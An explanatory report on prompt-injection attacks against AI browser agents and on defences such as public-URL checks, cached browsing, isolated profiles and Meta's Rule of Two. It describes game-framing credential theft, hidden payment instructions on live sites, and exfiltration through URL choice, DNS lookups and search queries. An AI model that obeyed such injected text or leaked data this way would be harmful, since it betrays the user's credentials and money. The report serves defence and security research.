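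In June 2026, the browser security company LayerX showed that a web page could trick agents into leaking login details by presenting the visit as a game and leading them to treat the fiction as real. According to The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*, the last step sent the agents to the user's GitHub repository, where they collected the details and passed them on. The agents reported the theft as a completed objective. The stolen details were a harmless text file that LayerX had prepared.

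eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* lists the six tools that LayerX tested: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. The technique worked on all of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* reports that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas and that Perplexity closed LayerX's report without acting. Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond. Anthropic tried to fix its extension, but LayerX said the patch failed.

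Unlike Trajectory Labs, LayerX attacked finished products, and the same idea worked on all six. But LayerX developed its technique until it worked, so the result doesn't give a success rate, and the test was run before Opus 5 came out. The test is good evidence that products on sale in June were vulnerable to an unfamiliar story, but weaker evidence about agents today.

### Attacks on live websites

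The case for relying on the model also depends on agents seldom encountering attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes reports by Google and the security company Forcepoint of injected instructions on real web pages. Google searched a collection of two to three billion pages crawled each month, including blogs, forums and comment sections.

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns in which malicious sites impersonated legitimate services to target AI agents (*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). The first targeted AI coding assistants with a page that looked like documentation for a Python library. The library was fake, and the page contained hidden text meant to make the agent send a payment (Paganini, 2026, *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*).

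SC Media adds that Zscaler traced the attacker to a GitHub account with ten repositories linked to such sites. Other sites asked agents for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. The second campaign tried to make AI models treat a copy of DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, as the real site, but SC Media says this failed.

Google's and Zscaler's findings show that attackers consider it worthwhile to try to control agents, but not how often agents obeyed them. The attackers Zscaler found also manipulated search results to rank their pages higher, so the share of malicious pages on the whole web is a poor guide to the risk. An agent looking for a cheap supplier or a local letting agency chooses its sites from search results, and an attacker can target the searches that agents are likely to make.

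### Retries and better attackers

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if the attacker can make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the 0.08% rate that Anthropic gives for Opus 4.8, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 1 − 0.9992^1000, or about 55%.

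In practice, attempts are not independent, because an agent that resists an attack once will often resist it again. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of attacks that people devised in public competitions. On the version in the July system card, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Allowing fifteen attempts raised the success rate to 20.0%, which is more than six times as high but below the 38% that the formula gives.

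An attacker can also target many people's agents once instead of targeting one person repeatedly. If 10,000 agents visit a page whose attack works 0.08% of the time, the attacker can expect about eight successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. The other 9,992 failures do the attacker little harm unless someone notices and reports the page.

Attackers can also improve their methods. Between the July and September system cards, Gray Swan added 670 newer attacks and nine new scenarios to its benchmark. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, so a published figure can go out of date within two months. Fable 5.1 did better on the new version, at 1.0%, which suggests that newer models may keep pace with new attacks.

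Anthropic reports results for two versions of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which refines its attacks by trial and error. Gray Swan trained the new version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 coding scenarios, with no screening of incoming content, the success rate against Sonnet 5 was 0.3% for the old version and 19.47% for the new one. Against Opus 5, it rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Screening reduced the new version's success rate against Opus 5 to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

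Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, with good reason. Shade trained on the scenarios it later attacked and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker rarely knows the exact task and risks discovery with every failure. The test also left out the part of auto mode that checks actions. These rates don't apply to browsing, but they show how much results can change when only the attacker improves.

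Users may not get the model whose attack success rate the developer advertises. When filters on Fable 5.1 flag a request as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity or biology work, they can pass it to an older model. In the September browser test without safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in sessions that had switched to an older model, and 20 of those 21 were against Opus 4.8.

### How much containment low rates leave necessary

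OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would. It still recommends limiting what a successful attack can do. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to recognise liars, but assumes that some will succeed and uses software to cap the refunds.

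Anthropic's advice to users is stricter than one might expect from its attack success rates. The company tells them to start with trusted sites and to avoid unfamiliar sites and sites with content from unknown users. It also strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. Someone who followed this advice could not use the agent to search for flats on unfamiliar letting agencies' sites.

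The advice may be too cautious for that search. Current attack success rates may be low enough until the agent needs logins or private documents, because even a successful attack gains little. The expense claim carries more risk, because a single malicious receipt can do serious damage and an attacker could send similar ones to thousands of companies. A low success rate makes that damage less likely but doesn't reduce it when an attack succeeds, so the company also needs to limit what the agent can reach and send.

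## Opening only addresses already public, or stored copies of pages

An agent can leak data in the address of any page it opens. OpenAI's Safe Url check therefore tests whether the exact address was already public, independently of the user, rather than whether the site is on a trusted list.

The address that Fellou's agent opened on the attacker's site contained the title of the user's email, so probably nobody had ever published that address. The address of a newspaper article existed before the conversation began, so the agent can't have written anything from the conversation into it. OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain a user's private data. An earlier leak, for example, could have made an address containing that data public.

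### From the crawler to the warning

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that records the public addresses it finds on the web, much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to fetch an address, the software around the model checks whether the address is in the crawler's index. If it is, the agent loads the page or image without interrupting the user. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user the address with a warning that it may include information from the conversation. The user can then copy or open the link.

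Safe Url is a backstop for the rare cases in which an attack has already led the model to try to send something. According to OpenAI, it applies to navigations and bookmarks in the Atlas browser and to searches and navigations in Deep Research. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a similar rule for the agent in Google's Chrome, a fixed check that restricts the addresses a model generates to known, public ones.

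The index has to be independent because weaker rules have failed. OpenAI previously let ChatGPT open an address only if it had received that exact address, but Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that an attacker could still leak data by supplying the addresses. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025. Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude's web-fetching tool, which could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned and, as Willison (2026) explains, links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then stopped the tool from following them. In both attacks, the model could leak data without composing an address, by choosing among addresses the attacker had prepared.

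Checking exact addresses against a public index can stop some data theft that a domain rule allows. Willison describes an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant, in which a malicious email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, and Google Forms on that domain stores data sent in an ordinary page request. An exact-address check would have blocked the request, because an address containing the text of someone's emails would not have been in a public index.

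OpenAI has published little about how often the check stops real attacks. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether malicious content could make agents disclose a secret. ChatGPT leaked the secret in none of its 48 valid trials, while the model alone, accessed through OpenAI's API, leaked it in up to 100% of trials. Something in the product evidently helped, but the researchers couldn't determine what. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

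### What the choice of page can reveal

Even if every address is public, the agent's choice of which ones to open can carry information. Security researchers call this a covert channel, a way to communicate through something not designed for communication. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) traces the problem to the computer scientist Butler Lampson and argues that any claim about such a channel has to state its capacity.

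An attacker who can tell which of two pages the agent opened learns one bit. With four pages, a fetch can leak two bits, and with *N* pages it can leak at most log₂(*N*) bits. There are *N*^*k* possible sequences of *k* fetches, so together they can leak at most *k* × log₂(*N*) bits.

A 16-digit number has 10^16 possible values, or about 53 bits. With 1,024 distinguishable pages, each fetch can carry 10 bits, so sending the number takes six fetches.

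| Distinguishable pages | Maximum bits per fetch | Fewest fetches for a 16-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 54 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 3 |

*N* includes only the pages whose requests the attacker can observe. An attacker without access to Wikipedia's logs learns nothing from a visit to Wikipedia. But attackers can read the logs of their own sites, and a crawler that indexes the public web may index those sites too.

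The check still reduces the leak a great deal. An agent that can write its own addresses could send 2,000 characters of a contract in one or two requests. An agent limited to 1,024 public pages would need about a thousand fetches to send 2,000 random letters and digits, and the provider has a good chance of noticing that many. The check therefore protects long documents much better than short secrets such as a password, a card number or whether someone is ill.

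An agent can leak information this way without following any malicious instruction. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, placed a link to further references on pages that agents visited during research tasks. The link led to a site offering several topics, and the agents' choices among them showed what they were looking for. The researchers identified the right topic in 93.8% of cases when there were four distinct topics, but in only 50% when there were sixteen.

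These figures show that an agent's choice can convey much less information than the bound allows. If the errors were spread evenly over the wrong topics, the four-way choice conveyed about 1.6 of its possible 2 bits, and the sixteen-way choice about 1 of its possible 4. The sixteen-way choice conveyed less because the agent chose less reliably. But a hijacked agent told exactly what each page stands for may make fewer errors, so a defender should plan for the bound.

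Liang and colleagues then narrowed the topic over several rounds. They tested four agents on 500 questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and needed an average of 6.5 rounds per question. The concepts they recovered scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 means nothing is missing or wrong. In a control test on one agent, replacing its choices with random ones reduced the score from 0.81 to 0.10, so the information came from the choices.

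The menus were generated during the attack, so a check against an independent index should block their new addresses. To get past the check, an attacker would have to publish menus for every subject of interest beforehand and wait for the index's crawler to find them.

### Rehberger's assessment

OpenAI acknowledges the remaining leak in its paper *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. In 2023, Rehberger had described leaking data with one address per character. He notes that a larger website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for the letters and digits, and that an attacker could extend the vocabulary to thousands. He considers the problem unsolved but calls the check "a significant improvement" because it makes attacks more complex.

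Rehberger suggests two further measures. The first is to stop the agent from visiting the same full address twice in one session. An attacker who uses one page per character would then fail at the first repeated character. But the bound hardly changes, because there are still almost 2^60 possible sequences of six different pages chosen from 1,024. A different code would therefore still fit the 16-digit number into six fetches.

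The other measure is caching. The provider keeps each response for a few minutes and reuses it when the agent requests the page again. The attacker's server receives only the first request, so caching limits the leak about as much as a ban on repeat visits would. Caching interferes less with legitimate tasks, because the agent can still return to a page it has read.

Both measures work better if the attacker cannot tell the order of the requests, and Rehberger notes that requests may arrive out of order. If the order were lost completely and the agent could fetch each page only once, sending the 16-digit number would take seven fetches instead of six with a set of 1,024 pages. A set of 36 pages could not encode the number in one session, because the attacker would learn only whether the agent had opened each page, which is at most 36 bits. A new session could reveal up to 36 more bits.

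Limiting the number of fetches more directly reduces how much data an attack can leak. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) reports that ChatGPT at the time opened at most ten addresses per prompt, so an attack that leaked one character per address could leak only ten characters. The same limit would also interrupt an agent comparing a dozen sellers.

Rehberger's last concern is that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of new features. He had already found that the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS lacked an early version, which OpenAI introduced in December 2023. As he understands it, ChatGPT also treats any address in the user's own message as safe for that chat. This is sensible if the user typed the address, but less so if they pasted in an email without reading its links.

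### Reading from stored copies

All these leaks require the attacker's server to receive a request that depends on what the agent knows. Liang and colleagues tested a defence that weakens this dependence. Their software fetches every resource a page links to, whatever the user's task, and the agent then chooses among the local copies. The attacker therefore sees requests for all the options. When the agent needs other pages, the software mixes the necessary requests with random ones. The defence reduced the recovery score from 0.89 to 0.39 but raised the number of page fetches per question from 6.5 to 27.9.

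A provider can go further and restrict the agent to copies of pages that the provider already holds. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced such a setting in February for organisations with high security needs. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only cached content, and no live browsing request leaves the network OpenAI controls. The attacker can no longer distinguish between the agent's choices, so *N* is effectively 1 and log₂(1) is zero. This holds only if the provider doesn't fetch missing pages on demand, because such a fetch would reveal which page the agent requested.

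OpenAI extended the setting to personal accounts in June, though it says most users don't need it. The current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, warns that search results may be limited, unavailable or stale. The setting also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web. It doesn't change network access in Codex, and people with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat. This is convenient for chats that contain nothing private, but a user frustrated by stale results may also turn it off in a chat that contains private information.

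Connected apps are the main remaining way for data to leak. Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable them in workspaces that an organisation manages, so the administrator has to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against enabling actions that write data unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak. Malicious instructions can also still reach the model, because a stored page can contain them. Such an instruction could make ChatGPT recommend a dishonest letting agency, even though it couldn't make ChatGPT send the agency the user's budget.

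### Queries, forms and logins

Both measures work poorly with search boxes, because many sites put the visitor's query into the address of the results page. An agent that searches a letting agency's site for two-bedroom flats below a certain rent may create an address that no crawler has seen, although the query is harmless and the agency needs it to find matching flats. An index lookup can't distinguish a new address that contains a rent limit from one that contains a passport number. The user can, but a search across twenty agencies could produce twenty warnings, which the user may click through without reading.

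With stored copies, the provider can search its own collection without contacting any agency. The agent may find an agency's general listings there, but probably not the results for this query, and some of the flats may no longer be available. A week-old copy is usually good enough for a question about tenancy law, but it won't include a flat listed this morning.

A booking form causes a different problem, because an address check can miss what the agent enters. Some forms add the entries to the address, where the check can catch them, but others use POST, which sends them in the body of the request to an address that is the same for every visitor and may well be public. A page can also send text in the background as the agent types, as Rehberger's page did in the attack on Operator. If a crawler had indexed that page, the agent could have opened it under the public-address rule and typed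 in the user's email address without navigating anywhere else. Lockdown Mode prevents this by turning off agent mode, which also stops the agent from making the booking.

A public address can lead to private content when the page is behind a login. The address of a webmail inbox may be the same for every user, with the browser's cookies determining whose messages appear. An address check would let the agent open the inbox and read the messages, and would limit only what the agent could later send through other addresses. The page for a customer's own order, however, may have a unique address that no crawler has seen, so the check could trigger a warning about a harmless visit. A stored copy of either page would normally show only the login screen, because the crawler has no account. In Lockdown Mode, private material has to come from files that the user uploads or from apps that remain available.

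Both measures therefore suit tasks that only involve reading public pages. Stored copies are the safer choice when the agent also holds confidential material and the pages needn't be current, such as when a lawyer asks for published commentary on a clause in a client's contract. The public-address check suits tasks that need live pages, if the user can accept a leak of a few dozen bits. The first stage of the flat search is such a task because the agent knows so little about the user.

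Neither measure can make it safe for the agent to act. To request a viewing or submit a rental application, the agent has to send new information to a live site. Stored copies make that impossible, and an address check may not detect it. A hijacked agent working on the expense claim could do damage without opening any new web address. For these tasks the user has to give the agent a live browser or desktop, and the possible damage then depends on which accounts and files the agent can reach.

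## Separate browser profiles, accounts and machines

Isolation gives the agent its own browser profile, account or machine, without the user's logins, saved data or files. Unlike a network perimeter, it doesn't restrict which sites the agent can visit. A malicious page on a letting agency's site can still take control of the agent, but the attacker gets only the data and accounts that the agent has. In the terms used in the argument against allowlists, isolation doesn't change T, the sites that the task needs, but it shrinks H, the sites where an attacker could do harm, because the agent is no longer signed in to most of them.

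### Attacks on browsers without isolation

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes attacks on several browsers with built-in agents. It divides an agent's surroundings into four trust zones, which should exchange data only in controlled ways. The first is the chat context, which is the conversation and whatever else the agent's software keeps on the user's machine. The second is the third-party servers that run the model. The third is browsing origins, the sites the user visits, each of which is its own zone. The fourth is the external network, which is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages.

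Trail of Bits then sorts unwanted data flows between the zones into four classes. Its first recommendation is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's data. The last column shows how a separate browser would affect each class.

| Class | Data flow | Attack that worked | Effect of a separate browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Outside text enters the conversation | A document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon | None |
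| CTX_IN | Private data from a site enters the conversation | The agent read the user's name on a site where the user was logged in | Prevents it until the user signs in there |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the conversation changes the user's logins or history | The agent opened a login link that put the user in the attacker's account | Keeps the change out of the user's own browser |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the conversation reaches an outside server | The agent wrote the user's name into a web address and opened it | None, but the agent has less to leak |

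The most serious thefts combined INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT. In one, a shared text file on GitHub contained instructions for the agent to open a different site, find the logged-in user's name and put it into a web address. The agent's request to the second site included the user's cookies, so the site returned the user's own page.

Trail of Bits also found ways to get data out through approved domains. In one, an agent requested an invented host such as leaked-data.wikipedia.org, and the DNS lookup exposed the data to anyone monitoring unencrypted lookups. In another, an agent searched Google for the stolen data together with very rare terms. The attacker could then find the query in Google Search Console, which shows site owners the searches in which their pages appeared. If these leaks are so hard to prevent, it is safer to keep the data away from the agent.

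Trail of Bits acknowledges that a separate browser is restrictive because the agent can't use the services where the user is already signed in. Its other short-term suggestions also have drawbacks. Giving the agent one narrow tool per service, such as a tool only for Gmail, could require dozens of tools. Showing users the exact text that reaches the model helps with short documents, but people may accept long ones without reading them.

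For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. If an agent's conversation contained material from one origin, the agent could send requests only to that origin. If it contained material from several, the agent could send no requests. Trail of Bits also recommends research systems such as CaMeL, which track where data came from and who may receive it.

Trail of Bits didn't name the browsers because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure, so outsiders can't tell which have since improved. It also found that the models' training did little to stop attacks, though that may no longer be true of the best models.

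### Four grades of isolation

A logged-out session is the weakest form of isolation. The browser withholds its existing cookies, so sites treat the agent as a new visitor. A separate browser profile has its own cookies, history, saved passwords and extensions. A separate operating-system account also uses the computer's file permissions to restrict the agent's access to the user's files. The strongest form is a separate machine, either virtual (a computer simulated in software) or remote.

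| Grade | What a hijacked agent can no longer reach | What it can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out session | Accounts where the user is already signed in | The conversation, and any history, saved passwords or files that the product lets the agent use |
| Separate browser profile | Also the history, saved passwords and extensions of the everyday profile | Accounts signed in to in the new profile, and any files and programs that the product lets the agent use |
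| Separate operating-system account | Also the user's private files and the data of the user's own programs | Shared folders, programs installed for everyone, and the local network |
| Separate machine | Also the rest of the user's computer and, if the machine is remote, the local network | Whatever the user copies to it or signs in to on it |

In every grade the agent can still reach the open web and see the details of the task. The table is accurate only if the software has no flaw that lets an attacker break out. This is least safe to assume for the first two grades, where only the browser separates the agent from the user's files. Trail of Bits notes that many browsers with agents run versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker could use prompt injection to send the agent to a page that exploits an unfixed flaw.

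An agent on an office computer uses the local network, so it may be able to open internal pages that trust any machine in the building. Its requests also come from the user's internet connection, which can reveal the user's location. In one of Trail of Bits' attacks, the agent searched for the closest restaurants, worked out the city from the results and sent it to the attacker. A logged-out session may not prevent this, because a search engine can often estimate a visitor's location from the connection alone. If the agent ran on a remote machine in a data centre, the results would usually point to the wrong city.

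### Products with isolation built in

When a user turns on AI browsing, Brave creates a separate profile for the agent that shares no cookies, logins, caches or other site data with the everyday profile. Brave says many users are signed in to banks and email in their main profile, so the separation limits the harm if its other defences fail. The agent also can't open the browser's settings pages or any page without HTTPS encryption. Since May 2026, people have been able to test the feature in all of Brave's release channels by switching on an experimental flag. On its help page, Brave suggests using the agent to compare prices across shops and tells users to avoid sensitive tasks.

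OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in ChatGPT Atlas, in which the agent used no existing cookies and was not logged in to any account unless the user specifically approved it. Outside this mode, the agent could use sites where the user was signed in. In both modes, it couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs, and Willison quotes OpenAI's statement that it couldn't access saved passwords or autofill data.

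*OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired Atlas on August 9, 2026 and moved its browsing agent into the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes the three options users now have. The app's built-in browser has its own cookies and logins, separate from Chrome's. A cloud browser runs remotely. An extension for Chrome uses the person's existing profile and open sessions, so it isn't isolated.

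When a user needs to sign in to a site in ChatGPT's built-in browser, ChatGPT may suggest the Chrome extension if the user is already signed in to that site in Chrome. This saves typing a password, but it gives the agent access to every other account in that Chrome profile. Signing in once in the built-in browser takes longer but exposes only that account.

Windows 11 has an experimental feature that runs an agent in its own workspace. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the workspace as a separate Windows session with its own desktop, where the agent works while the user does something else. The agent also has its own account, which Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) specifies as a standard account, without administrator rights. Separate accounts also make it possible to tell the agent's actions from the user's in the logs.

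The separation is far from complete, because an agent that can't open any of the user's files is of little use on a desktop. With the user's consent, the agent can read and write in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user can always allow this, be asked each time or never allow it, but the choice applies to all six folders. Many people keep nearly everything they would mind losing in those folders, including files such as passport scans. By default, the agent can also use any program installed for all users, although an administrator can install programs for particular accounts instead.

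Microsoft chose a separate session because it is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* recommends stronger separation to developers who build computer-use agents. It advises them to use a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, and to avoid giving the model sensitive data such as login details. An earlier version of the advice, Anthropic's *Computer use*, combined the dedicated machine with a list of permitted domains. A developer whose agent needs the open web can use the dedicated machine without the list.

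Companies can also rent a separate machine for the agent. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) presents Cloud PCs, which are Windows computers that run in Microsoft's data centres, as workspaces for agents as well as people. A new Cloud PC has none of an employee's personal files. But if the company connects it to the internal network and signs the agent in with the employee's work account, a hijacked agent can reach much of what it could have reached from the employee's own computer.

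### What a clean profile does about malicious extensions

A profile also determines which extensions run alongside the agent. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports an attack that the security company Forever Security named BragJack. In this attack, one browser extension could hijack the AI assistants in the four browsers named in the title, as well as the Claude in Chrome extension.

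In all five products, a model on the company's servers directs a component in the browser that can take actions such as viewing the screen or clicking. The component accepts commands from only one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. Forever Security's extension inserted its own code into that page and issued commands from there. It needed only two common permissions, one to alter the browser's network traffic and one, also used by ad blockers, to change web pages. Training a model to ignore suspicious text offers little protection against this, because the commands come from the extension.

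In Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could make the agent act for the attacker. In Chrome itself, it couldn't control the agent, but it could read files on the computer and turn on the camera and microphone. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July.

The Hacker News notes that these were demonstrations and that the malicious extension had to be installed in the victim's browser already. That condition is plausible. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Socket identified 19 malicious extensions for Chrome and Edge.

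A new profile starts without the user's existing extensions, so a malicious extension in the everyday profile can't insert code into the agent's pages. The protection lasts only while the user keeps the new profile clean. ChatGPT's built-in browser supports extensions, and someone who misses their ad blocker may well install one. Claude in Chrome is itself an extension, so its profile needs at least that one.

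Comet also shows that a separate profile alone doesn't protect a computer's files from a hijacked agent. Forever Security hijacked Comet's agent and could then read any file on the computer. A clean profile would have kept the extension out, but an attacker who found another way to control the agent could still have read the files. Protecting them requires a browser that denies the agent access to files, or a separate account or machine.

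### What returns when the user signs in

When a task needs a login, someone has to sign in inside the isolated environment. The site sets its cookie there, so a hijacked agent can do whatever that account allows, though it still can't reach the user's other accounts.

A separate browser profile signed in only to Instagram would have given no protection against an attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated, because the attack needed only that one account. The company sent a malicious direct message to a user, who then asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message. The agent followed the instructions in the message and collected contact names or pieces of other conversations. It could send them to an outside server or, if it had a tool for using the page, through Instagram's own chat.

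Logins also accumulate. Brave keeps the agent's profile and its data after the user closes the window, so a login from Monday's task may still work during Friday's. Suppose a user signs in to three new sites a week and never clears the profile, and each session lasts the two weeks that the cookie standard suggests. The profile will then contain about six working logins at any time, or more if sites renew their sessions at each visit. Clearing the cookies after every task limits the profile to the logins that the current task needs, but the user then has to sign in again each time.

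Comparing prices usually needs no login. The agent can visit a dozen shops in a logged-out session, where a malicious shop learns little more than which product the user wants, though it can still make the agent recommend a bad offer. The comparison may also leave out member discounts or delivery charges that depend on an address. For most purchases these are small losses, and the user can check the final price before paying.

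An agent can find a flight while logged out, but to book it, the agent must give the airline the passenger's name and a payment, and often a date of birth and passport number. Booking as a guest keeps the agent out of the user's airline account, where it could spend frequent-flyer miles or cancel another trip. But the agent still handles the personal details in a session where it has already read pages from many unknown sites.

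The user can avoid this by making the booking in their own browser. The agent supplies only the flight number and date, and the user opens the airline's site themselves, because a hijacked agent could link to a fake copy. This loses some of the convenience, but the agent still does the search, which is much of the work.

An agent has to be logged in for the whole task of downloading a bank statement, because the task is to fetch private data. A fresh profile used only for the bank protects the user's mail, shopping accounts and work systems, but it can't protect the statement or the bank account from the agent. Even the bank's own pages can contain injected instructions, because a person who sends a payment can often write a short reference that appears in the recipient's transactions. The risk is probably low, since a few dozen characters leave little room for a persuasive story, but it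 rises if the agent opens other sites in the same session. Many users will reasonably decide to download the statement themselves, since that takes a minute.

### Narrower credentials

If the agent needs a credential, the user or company can give it one that allows less access. The cleanest way is to create a separate account for the agent. Meta gives its internal agents their own credentials, and each request carries a signed token that identifies both the agent and the employee it works for (Meta, 2026). Meta can therefore set rules for each agent, such as whether it may modify a given database, instead of letting it do everything the employee can.

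An account like this would help with the expense claim. The company could let the agent create draft claims but not change the bank account that receives the reimbursement. The employee could forward receipts to a separate mailbox, so that a hijacked agent would find only receipts there, and the company could block that mailbox from sending mail outside the company. A malicious receipt could still make the agent enter a false amount, but whoever approves the draft could catch it.

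Such accounts are practical where the company runs the system or its supplier offers detailed permissions. On the open web, the user has to accept the permissions each site provides. A bank may offer a read-only login for an accountant, which would suit the statement task, but an ordinary shop usually has only one kind of customer account.

A spending limit on a payment card works on almost any site because the card issuer enforces it. If a flight costs €240 and the card allows €250, a fraudulent site can take at most €250. A single-use card also prevents later charges. The limit doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong flight for €230, and it doesn't protect a passport number from theft.

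A password manager can keep passwords out of the conversation with the model by filling in the login form directly when the agent requests a login. A good manager also checks the site's address and refuses to fill in a password on an imitation site. An attacker then can't keep the password for later or try it on other sites where the user has reused it. Many sites ask for the current password before changing it, so a hijacked agent may also be unable to lock the user out.

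Once the site has accepted the login, the agent can read the messages, place the order or change the delivery address, whether the password was entered by the agent, a password manager or the user. OpenAI instructs users to enter credentials in the browser, never in the chat, and then to check which account is active before letting ChatGPT continue.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta has turned these trade-offs into a general rule for designing agents. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* applies until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Until then, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

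- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but C also covers harmful changes, such as deleting a file or adding a new delivery address. Isolation is mainly a way to remove B. An agent that compares prices in a logged-out session has A and C, since even opening a page contacts an outside server. The lawyer's agent that reads stored copies of web pages alongside a confidential contract has A and B, as long as it can't send anything out or change anything.

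The rule makes an exception for tasks that need all three properties, but Meta then requires supervision, such as approval by a person (Moen, 2025, *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*). Booking a flight after an open-web search is one such task if the agent does it all in one session, and the expense claim is another.

Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, but an agent with only two of the three properties can still do harm. Trail of Bits' login-link attack needed A (untrusted input) and C (the ability to change state or communicate externally), but no private data. The agent read a malicious page and signed the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might later enter something sensitive. In an isolated profile, the attack would not affect the user's everyday browser, but a user who took over the agent's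 window could still enter sensitive information in the attacker's account. An agent without any private data could also post spam or send abusive messages through a site that accepts them from anyone.

The rule applies to each session, so a designer can sometimes split a task between sessions. One agent searches for flights with A and C, and a second, which starts with an empty conversation, books the chosen flight with B and C on the airline's own site. The information passed between them must be short and easy to check, because a page of notes from the first agent could contain an attacker's instructions. A flight number, a date and a price leave much less room for instructions, and the user can compare them with the airline's page.

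Separating accounts is harder when a task needs two of them at the same time. The airline may send a confirmation code to the user's email, so the booking agent also needs access to the mailbox, where it can read messages from strangers. A separate profile doesn't keep the two accounts apart, because the agent has to use both. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, points out that agents often have to work across the boundaries that browsers maintain between sites.

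## Limits on which sites an agent may read and act on

A booking agent that needs both an airline's site and the user's mailbox can't keep the two accounts in separate profiles, but the browser can still limit what the agent does on each site. It might let the agent read the mailbox to get a confirmation code, but type only on the airline's pages. A malicious email could still mislead the agent, but the agent could not forward the user's mail. It could copy what it had read only into the airline's forms.

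An egress allowlist can't let an agent read an inbox while stopping it from sending messages, because both actions connect to the mail provider. The browser can base limits on which site each part of a page came from and whether the agent is about to read, click or type. It can apply a limit for a single task, and it can restrict the agent without restricting the user. Unlike an egress allowlist, the agent's list doesn't have to include third-party hosts that supply a page's images unless the agent needs to use those images.

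Site-level limits restrict the agent but not the scripts on the pages it visits. Once the agent types something into a permitted page, those scripts can send the text elsewhere. The protection therefore depends mostly on which sites the agent may type on.

### Seven browsers without consistent limits

In early 2026, several browsers let their agents carry data between sites that the same-origin policy keeps apart. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with AI assistants in late January and early February. They built test pages on two domains, some with an iframe, which shows one page inside another. They then asked each assistant to summarise a page, describe other tabs or type into a box. They recorded only what each assistant did, so a refusal could have come from the browser's design or the model's training.

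| Assistant | Reads frames from other sites | Types into pages when the user asks | Followed instructions on the test page | Reads passwords shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas without Agent Mode | No | With permission | With permission | No |
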